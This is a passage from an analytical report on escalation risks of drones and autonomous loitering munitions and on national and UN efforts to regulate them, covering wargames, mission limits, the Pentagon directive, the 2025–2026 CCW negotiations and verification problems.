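*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All four countries have AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the researchers wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

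The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article recounts the moves. After China announced that it would impose its will on the region, the American side used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from an AI decision-support system, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched. China's AI next directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade confused the Americans and failed.

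China then used submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed cargo ship sank. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died until Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The damaged fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

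RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame, but the players' moves support another explanation at least as well. Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine after several attacks on machines, which China may have considered low-risk because nobody was aboard. The two allies had also failed to understand an AI-designed blockade. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article emphasises both factors. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but she says the first human deaths made it "a different game".

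RAND also suggests that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves. A government that fears losing the initiative may therefore be drawn towards the more dangerous arrangement.

RAND calls the work exploratory. A single game can show that a path to war is possible and reveal risks that its designers had missed, but it can't show how likely that path is. If one game is played and it escalates, that result rules out, at 95% confidence, only an escalation rate below one in 20 for such games.

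### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg ran seven games and compared them. His 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked with drones or air defences. In each game, a team of three to five people acted as American military planners. They had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally.

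Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned each team to one of two versions of the scenario. Four teams learned that Katunia had shot down an unarmed Predator drone, and three learned that it had shot down an MC-12 aircraft and killed its crew of four. The versions were otherwise identical.

| | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
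| Recommended a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone recommended diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, or a show of force. Several players joked about the loss, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." On a team that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The teams that had lost a crew still tried to limit their strikes, for instance by targeting one missile site or military hangars.

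Lin-Greenberg cautions that seven games are too few for firm statistics. Still, if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance (about 3%) that those three were exactly the teams that lost a crew.

He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so they weren't reacting only to deaths. Neither experiment included an opposing team that could respond, and civilian leaders might have chosen differently.

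Russia's responses to two real shootdowns differed in a similar way. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone, an RQ-4 Global Hawk. The World (2022) argues that no wider war followed because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead of bombing Iran.

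But the United States only narrowly held back. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off strikes on three sites ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die. He called that disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Concern for Iranian lives mattered as well as the absence of an American crew, and a president who had not asked how many people would die might have gone ahead.

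Drones may also lead to more incidents, since governments send them where they wouldn't risk a pilot and opponents shoot them down more readily. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, accepts that drones make conflict more frequent but argues that each conflict is less likely to escalate. Boston University's account of his talk, also titled *The Remote Revolution*, calls the first effect a moral hazard. Suppose crewed flights cause 10 incidents a year, each with a 20% chance of escalating, and drones cause 50, each with a 5% chance. On average, the drones would produce 2.5 escalations a year and the crewed flights 2. Nobody knows the real figures, so restraint after a single shootdown doesn't prove that drones make war less likely overall.

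### From lost drones to munitions that choose targets

Part of this research should also apply to loitering munitions. If Katunia had shot down a Switchblade, the American teams would probably have cared even less, because an army expects to lose a munition every time it uses one.

What a munition hits affects escalation much more than the loss of the munition itself. Lin-Greenberg's players were responding to an attack on their own aircraft, and they stayed calm because it had no crew. When an uncrewed munition kills soldiers, the victims' government has lost people, so its position is closer to that of the three teams whose crew had died, all of which recommended strikes.

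A government's reaction is harder to predict if it learns that software chose the target. Leaders who believed this might be less angry, as people often are after an accident. Or they might be angrier because the attacker had released a weapon it couldn't control, or they might fear that more munitions would do the same. Lin-Greenberg's design could test this by having teams respond to an attack that killed four soldiers. Some teams would learn that an operator had picked the target, some that software had picked it, and some that an operator had redirected the munition in flight.

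### Attacks in 2025

Three conflicts in 2025 involved cheap drones and loitering munitions in the situations that worry strategists. On 8 May, India said it had attacked air-defence radars in Pakistan, and Pakistan's army said India had used Harop loitering munitions. Two days later, the two nuclear powers attacked each other's air bases, then agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

On 1 June, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries it had sent into Russia. The drones struck bases housing bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack, which fits the Atlantic Council's argument, though the two countries had already been at war for more than three years. On 13 June, Israel opened its war against Iran partly with drones its agents had smuggled into the country. Israeli officials said these drones hit air defences and missile launchers.

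The Israeli attack is the clearest example of small drones in an opening strike on air defences. But governments planned all three attacks and chose the targets, so none of them shows that autonomy or re-tasking caused the escalation. The petrol-station strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is closer to such a case, but investigators' findings about the drone don't show that the war widened because of the strike. To show that autonomy caused an escalation, investigators would need evidence that software chose a target nobody had approved and that the other side's leaders widened the war in response.

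### Hotlines, notification and distance

Governments can reduce some of these risks without banning any weapon. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, but that countries can already use confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation rather than limits on weapons. They also note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

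A hotline like the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, helps most after an accident. It would hardly help during an exchange where each reaction takes two minutes. A caller also has to know what happened before explaining it, so an army needs a record of each munition's orders and software version that it can retrieve within minutes. The army could make its explanation more believable by sharing part of that record, or by grounding all munitions of the same type for a day, which a government that had attacked on purpose would be less willing to do.

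If an army loses contact with a munition, warning the other side before the munition does harm works better than notifying it afterward. The army could say where the munition was last seen and when it should run out of fuel. The other side could then shoot it down and would have some reason to believe that any strike was unintended. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies is a partial precedent, since it provided for exchanging information about collisions and other incidents at sea. Two countries in a crisis might give such warnings, but countries already at war rarely would.

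Governments could also agree on areas that neither side's munitions may enter, such as those around early-warning radars and nuclear command posts. Armies would set these areas as forbidden zones in the mission parameters, with a margin wide enough to allow for navigation errors caused by jamming. This is easiest for large fixed radars, whose positions are already known, but no government would reveal the locations of its mobile missiles.

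In the earlier example, suppose an agreement on excluded areas convinces B that the chance of an attack on its radar and command post has fallen from 5% to 0.5%. B's expected loss drops from about 9 to about 4.5, almost as low as if the munitions could attack only depots. The worst case is still 103, because A could remove the excluded areas from the software overnight. The agreement would therefore do much more to reassure leaders who weigh probabilities than leaders who prepare for the worst.

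Keeping these munitions far from nuclear forces can limit the worst damage they could do. A munition with a range of 80 kilometres can't attack a radar 150 kilometres away, whatever its software contains, and the other side can use satellite images to partly check where the launchers are. Two armies could agree to keep such launchers out of range of each other's nuclear forces. Aircraft can carry munitions closer, as the Arizona test with the MQ-9 showed, and so can lorries. The agreement would have to cover both, though nobody could reliably detect a few drones hidden in a lorry. Each government could also keep re-taskable munitions away from its own nuclear bases and launchers, and refuse to put nuclear warheads on them, so that nobody who sees one take off has to wonder whether it is nuclear.

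## Limits proposed by militaries, states and the Red Cross

Keeping a munition out of range of a nuclear base works because reprogramming cannot give it more fuel. Most other limits are software settings that someone with the right access can change between flights or even during one, so their strength depends on the rules about who may change them.

Most proposals for weapons that choose their own targets would limit the types of target, the area, the length of the search and the number of attacks. If planners permit only rocket launchers, a munition won't attack anything it identifies as a lorry, though it may still mistake a lorry for a launcher. A smaller area contains fewer lorries that could be mistaken for launchers. A shorter search gives people less time to move into the area after the planners last checked it. If the recognition model misidentifies every target, a limit of two attacks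 means at most two wrong attacks.

### One mission under three rules

In a hypothetical mission, a commander sends four munitions to hunt rocket launchers in a 10-by-10-kilometre valley. They may search for half an hour and attack twice. The valley contains 20 civilian vehicles, and the recognition model wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, which is an average of 0.4 vehicles in this valley. After ten minutes, the launchers drive into a town just outside the valley.

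If the operator can change the area without anyone else's approval, moving one boundary outwards by 6 kilometres takes a few seconds. The search area grows by only 60%, but it now includes the town's 500 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of wrongly flagged vehicles rises from 0.4 to 10.4. The limit of two attacks still applies, but both could now easily hit civilians. The commander approved the mission with sensible limits and may not know that the area and the risk to civilians have grown.

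If the software locks the area at launch, the munitions stay in the valley and the launchers get away, perhaps to fire on another town that evening. The operator can't shrink the area either. If refugees come down the valley road, the operator can't exclude just the road and has to call off the whole mission to protect them.

A better rule would let the operator narrow any limit immediately but require a second person's approval to widen one. That person would first have to make a new estimate of civilian harm, which takes minutes, and the launchers may fire or leave in the meantime. Still, wrongly widening a limit can kill people who were in no danger before, which is worse than losing a target, the usual result of wrongly narrowing one.

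Anyone who can load different software can remove even a locked setting, as DJI did with its enforced no-fly zones. Fuel is harder to change, but limiting it protects only places beyond the weapon's range.

### Stopping a munition and recording what it did

A stop order works only if it reaches all the munitions that could take over the attack, overrides their other orders and arrives before the last seconds of the dive. Designers can also make a munition stop itself when it reaches a limit. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes "runtime assurance", in which a monitor checks the main software during flight and keeps it within tested bounds, if necessary by switching to a simpler mode or returning control to a person.

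A monitor that compares only position and time with the permitted values can be a small program, which makes it much easier to test than a recognition model. But it can't detect whether the vehicle below is a launcher, and it depends on the munition's navigation, which jamming can disrupt.

If an attack goes wrong, investigators need to know which software version the munition carried, which limits applied, who changed them, and which orders the munition received or rejected. The munition has to transmit this record before it explodes, and jamming may cut off the last minutes. The control station should therefore keep a copy of everything it sends, which would at least show what the operator tried to do. The Lieber Institute post warns that rapid updates make it harder to keep such records current, and that companies' proprietary algorithms restrict what government reviewers can examine.

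Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require developers who use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. These records could help investigators find out how programmers made a version of a munition's software, but investigators would need a separate log to find out which munitions carried it.

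### The Pentagon's directive of 2023

The US Department of Defense's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. Under the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". American officials read this to mean that a person can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, without having to approve every target. The commander who set the valley's limits might therefore have met the requirement before take-off.

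The directive requires tests in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If anyone later changes the weapon, or it changes through machine learning, testers must check that its safety features still work. An update for recognising tanks covered in tyres would therefore need new tests. The directive doesn't set a number of trials or an acceptable error rate, so testers could satisfy it with very different amounts of evidence.

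Senior US officials, including the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its release to troops. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, which is when an army is most likely to rush an update.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most important exemption for loitering munitions covers semi-autonomous weapons, which "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, 2024). Other exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and systems that use non-lethal means against equipment.

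A munition that attacks only the tank its operator has marked is semi-autonomous. If a software update lets it find and choose tanks itself, it no longer qualifies for the exemption, even though its airframe and warhead haven't changed. Somebody has to notice that its status has changed before the next flight. The phrase "specific target groups" is also open to interpretation. Three launchers that an operator has seen beside a bridge are a specific group, but "any launcher in the valley" should not count as one.

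In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days, which meant by 28 September at the latest. No new version had appeared by late September, according to RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster that summarised a report by The Washington Post. No later announcement is known, so the 2023 directive appears to be still in force at the end of November.

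The definitions may be part of the difficulty. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions.

Other decisions suggest that the Pentagon's leaders want faster approvals. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said the military's procedures were not keeping up with changes in warfare, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

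Two days earlier, he had signed a memorandum that sets a target of 10 days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, once reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memorandum also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum doesn't apply to munitions that hunt vehicles on the ground. If the revised directive adopted the same rule, programmers who saw no new risk in their update could avoid another safety review.

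### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The directive binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Governments have sought international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding (CCW, 2025).

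The experts held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Their draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and recommends measures to ensure it, including the four mission limits.

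One recommended measure is that states ensure a weapon can't "significantly" modify its own mission parameters, including by learning during use, without human intervention. The clause doesn't define "significantly", so a weapon might make ten small changes that together amount to a large one. The clause also doesn't restrict what people may change, so the operator who, acting alone, moved the valley's boundary would have complied with it.

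Under another clause, states should review any modification made by people that has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Reviewers would probably have to look at an update that lets the weapon report tanks on weaker evidence, even though its purpose stays the same. They would also have to consider whether an update that adds an hour of search time changes the expected effects. The clause is therefore stricter than a rule that requires a new review only if the weapon's purpose changes.

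The wording on stopping a weapon is much weaker. States should ensure that people can deactivate it in good time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition that nobody can stop could therefore comply if it destroys itself when its search ends.

The draft also recommends restricting these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out attacks on soldiers, though some delegations may have read it differently.

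Most of these measures are phrased as things states "should" do. At the experts' March session, campaigners asked for the tests, legal reviews and similar measures to be mandatory, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026).

### What the final report kept and lost

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led work on a new draft dated 5 June 2026. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) also lists draft final reports dated 7 July and 3 September. The experts adopted the final report by consensus during the night of 4 September.

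Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed from the final version. The December draft contains none of these words, so some delegates apparently added them in 2026 and others later had them removed. Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states that weakened the text.

According to RTVI's summary of The Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours on the last day removing the requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, the reference to ethics, and a provision for people to check AI-chosen targets before a strike. The session was closed to observers, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks, and neither foreign ministry answered its questions. The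 December draft called for a human assessment of the legal duties that arise when a weapon chooses and attacks targets, but not for a check of every target. Either delegates added a stricter provision in 2026, or the newspaper's description simplifies a broader one.

Delegates discussed the final report the following week, and their statements show what happened to the clauses on changes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of the meeting.

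| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that changes its own mission limits | It should not be able to make significant changes without human intervention | France lists this limit among the missing elements |
| Review of modified weapons | States should review changes with a significant impact on targeting or effects | Missing, according to France; the United States says the experts needed more time |
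| Legal review of new weapons | States should carry it out | Apparently kept, since France misses only the review of modified weapons |
| Human control | Needed for compliance with international law, especially the law of armed conflict | Still required, but only for compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Limits on targets, area, duration and attacks | States should set them | The chair says the report includes measures for exercising control; Panama misses practical guidance |
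| Ethics | States should give ethical considerations due regard | Removed |

The clause on self-modification seems to have stayed in the draft until the last evening. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September, Turkey said a few hours before the report was adopted that a paragraph about mission parameters did not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person had already authorised. The next week, France said limits on such changes were missing. The experts therefore dropped or weakened the clause during those hours, unless Turkey and France meant different provisions.

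The final report does contain an agreed description of autonomous weapons. The chair explained that whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it "is capable of" doing, not on what its designers intended. This suits weapons whose purpose can be changed overnight. But his explanation doesn't settle whether a munition is "capable" of choosing targets if the software for doing so exists but nobody has loaded it yet.

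He also distinguished between a category of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and a particular formation that the attackers have identified themselves. A weapon whose software picks vehicles from the category still fits the description. The United States draws a similar line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An operator could turn a semi-autonomous munition into an autonomous one in flight by changing its order from "those four tanks" to "any tank in this area".

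### Why the Red Cross and many states want new rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict all others. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, allowing use only where no civilians are present, and requiring human supervision with the ability to intervene. Its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), made on 18 November 2026 during the review conference, urged states to act now.

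The ICRC mainly argues that attackers can't obey the rules protecting civilians unless they can predict and limit a weapon's effects, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). If a munition receives new software every week, each version would have to be predictable.

A ban on targeting people would help where camera images are least useful for judging who may lawfully be attacked. The law protects a wounded soldier who can no longer fight, but that soldier may look much like one who still can. The ban would not protect the driver of a lorry that the software has mistaken for a launcher, so the ICRC's other restrictions would still be necessary.

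Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons lack the judgement to weigh military advantage against civilian harm and can't interpret subtle human behaviour. Supporters can reply that a commander makes this judgement when setting the mission's limits. That answer is reasonable for a half-hour search of an empty valley, but if somebody then moves the search to a town or loads a different recognition model, it holds only if a person makes the judgement again.

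Austria, which wants a treaty, told the September meeting that many different national approaches could undermine the law. Modified weapons illustrate this concern, because two allies could receive the same update and only one might review it. South Africa said that after more than a decade of talks, it would be hard to justify not moving on to negotiations. Switzerland also wants a binding instrument, but would accept a mix of binding rules and political commitments.

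The UN human rights office adds that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of them. A treaty would not bind those groups directly, but it could reduce the number of finished weapons they might steal or buy. It would do less to stop them from copying recognition software.

Support for negotiations has grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states supporting them in August, including 66 parties to the CCW. By early September it counted 76 states, including 70 parties, or about 55% of the treaty's members. That would be enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW makes such decisions by consensus.

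### Why other states reject new rules

The United States argues that the law of armed conflict already applies to the use of any weapon. It wrote in a 2024 submission to the United Nations that a working definition therefore wasn't strictly necessary, though the lack of one had led to very different ideas about the outcome. In September 2026 its delegation welcomed the new description and said the experts needed more time to consider how existing rules apply and when to review modified weapons. It proposed specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Speaking at the UN on 22 September, President Trump rejected any "globalist" scheme to control AI, according to RTVI.

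Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It gave no figures for the reduction in harm. Better aim reduces harm only if the software has chosen the right target.

Turkey accepted the experts' text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and should not lead to a binding treaty. Turkey doesn't accept the duties in Additional Protocol I, because it isn't a party to that treaty. It also said that "control and human judgment" need not mean constant direct control, and that no state should have to share source code or training data. Turkey has an industry to protect, including STM, which makes the Kargu-2.

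India supports further talks but not a rush to a treaty. It said states face different security situations, and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hinder legitimate research. In its statement, China asked for a mandate acceptable to all but did not say whether the result should be binding.

Existing law covers much of the danger. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive, whether a person or the weapon chose the target. But it doesn't specify how many trials an update must pass, how large a change requires a new review or whether a second person must approve a wider search area. A government can set these rules in its own policy, as the United States partly did in Directive 3000.09. However, few countries are known to carry out Article 36 reviews, so it is risky to rely on national practice alone to control modified weapons.

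### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference instead gave government experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

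The president of the UN conference, who is Swiss, told reporters that countries agreed to "develop" a pact on killer robots because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. The president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

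The new mandate goes further than the old one because the experts must now produce an instrument instead of a list of elements for one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. But the UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

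The conference created no new restrictions. Its mandate doesn't guarantee that the clauses on self-modifying weapons and updates will return, although France and the United States have asked for more work on how to review modifications. If an army updates a munition's software only once a week, it will release about 104 versions over the two years. A list of approved weapons would soon be out of date, so a useful instrument would have to set rules for changes.

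Many more governments have backed negotiations in New York than in Geneva. In October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The committee includes all UN members, but the full Assembly normally votes on its resolutions later, and such resolutions don't bind states. Campaigners count 76 states that have said they are ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the experts' text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a state can support a call for negotiations and still object to this text.

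### Checking software that can change after an inspection

Even a strict treaty would be hard to verify, because an army can change a munition's software after an inspection. The December draft did not provide for inspections. It encouraged states to exchange information about their legal reviews, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets.

A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a software file, would solve part of the problem. In practice, any change to the file produces a different code. If a state has registered version 8, an inspector can confirm that a munition contains that version by comparing fingerprints, without seeing any source code. That would answer part of Turkey's objection. But inspectors couldn't tell from the fingerprint what version 8 would attack. To find that out, they would have to test the registered version on scenes they choose themselves.

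If 50 of an army's 1,000 munitions contain forbidden software, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. That result holds only at the time of the inspection, because technicians could load a different version on every munition the next day. A surprise inspection during a war is hardly realistic.

Software control can change even during a flight. In an American test in April 2026, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft flew for three hours while control passed between software from three companies, according to the Lieber Institute. An inspector who had checked only the software in control at take-off would have missed the other two programs. The test involved an aircraft, not an expendable munition, but the Air Force wants common connections between software and aircraft so that it can change suppliers more easily. These connections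 can make checking harder, but they also generate records that reviewers can examine.

Verifying records after a strike may be easier than verifying software before one. An army could send a neutral body a digital fingerprint of its command log every day without revealing the log. After a disputed strike, the army could reveal the relevant part, and the neutral body could confirm that nobody had changed it since. The check would detect later changes to the log, but not orders that were never recorded. Armies would also have to be willing to reveal the log, and few would do so for an enemy during a war.

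Governments can also check each other's procedures. The voluntary exchanges that the United States and India proposed could show whether a state has testers, legal reviewers and a rule about who may widen a mission, but not whether a unit followed that rule in a particular operation.

### The main safeguards

No safeguard covers every way a change can go wrong, so this section includes signed updates, hotlines and excluded areas, which address problems that mission limits and legal reviews don't.

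| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | The munition searches too widely or attacks too often | Wrong identifications within the limits |
| A second person's approval to widen a limit | An operator enlarges a mission alone | Both people may rely on the same outdated information |
| A short physical range | Somebody removes the limits in the software | Everything within that range |
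| A stop order that reaches the whole group | Another munition takes over a cancelled attack | Jamming, and the last seconds of a dive |
| Permission to attack that expires | A munition that has lost contact follows an old order | Attacks before the permission expires |
| Retesting after each change | An update spoils something that worked | Rare mistakes, and places nobody has tested |
| Legal review of modified weapons | The weapon no longer matches what reviewers approved | Disagreement about which changes are significant |
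| Signed updates | An outsider alters the software | Faulty software or unlawful orders from an authorised person |
| Version records and logs | Investigators can't explain a strike | The strike itself, and any minutes missing from the log |
| A ban on targeting people | Software attacks a soldier who is wounded or surrendering | People inside vehicles that the software misidentifies |
| Excluded areas and hotlines | An accident looks like a deliberate attack | Distrust, and exchanges too fast for a call |
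| A binding treaty | States apply different rules or none | States that stay outside, and software changed after an inspection |
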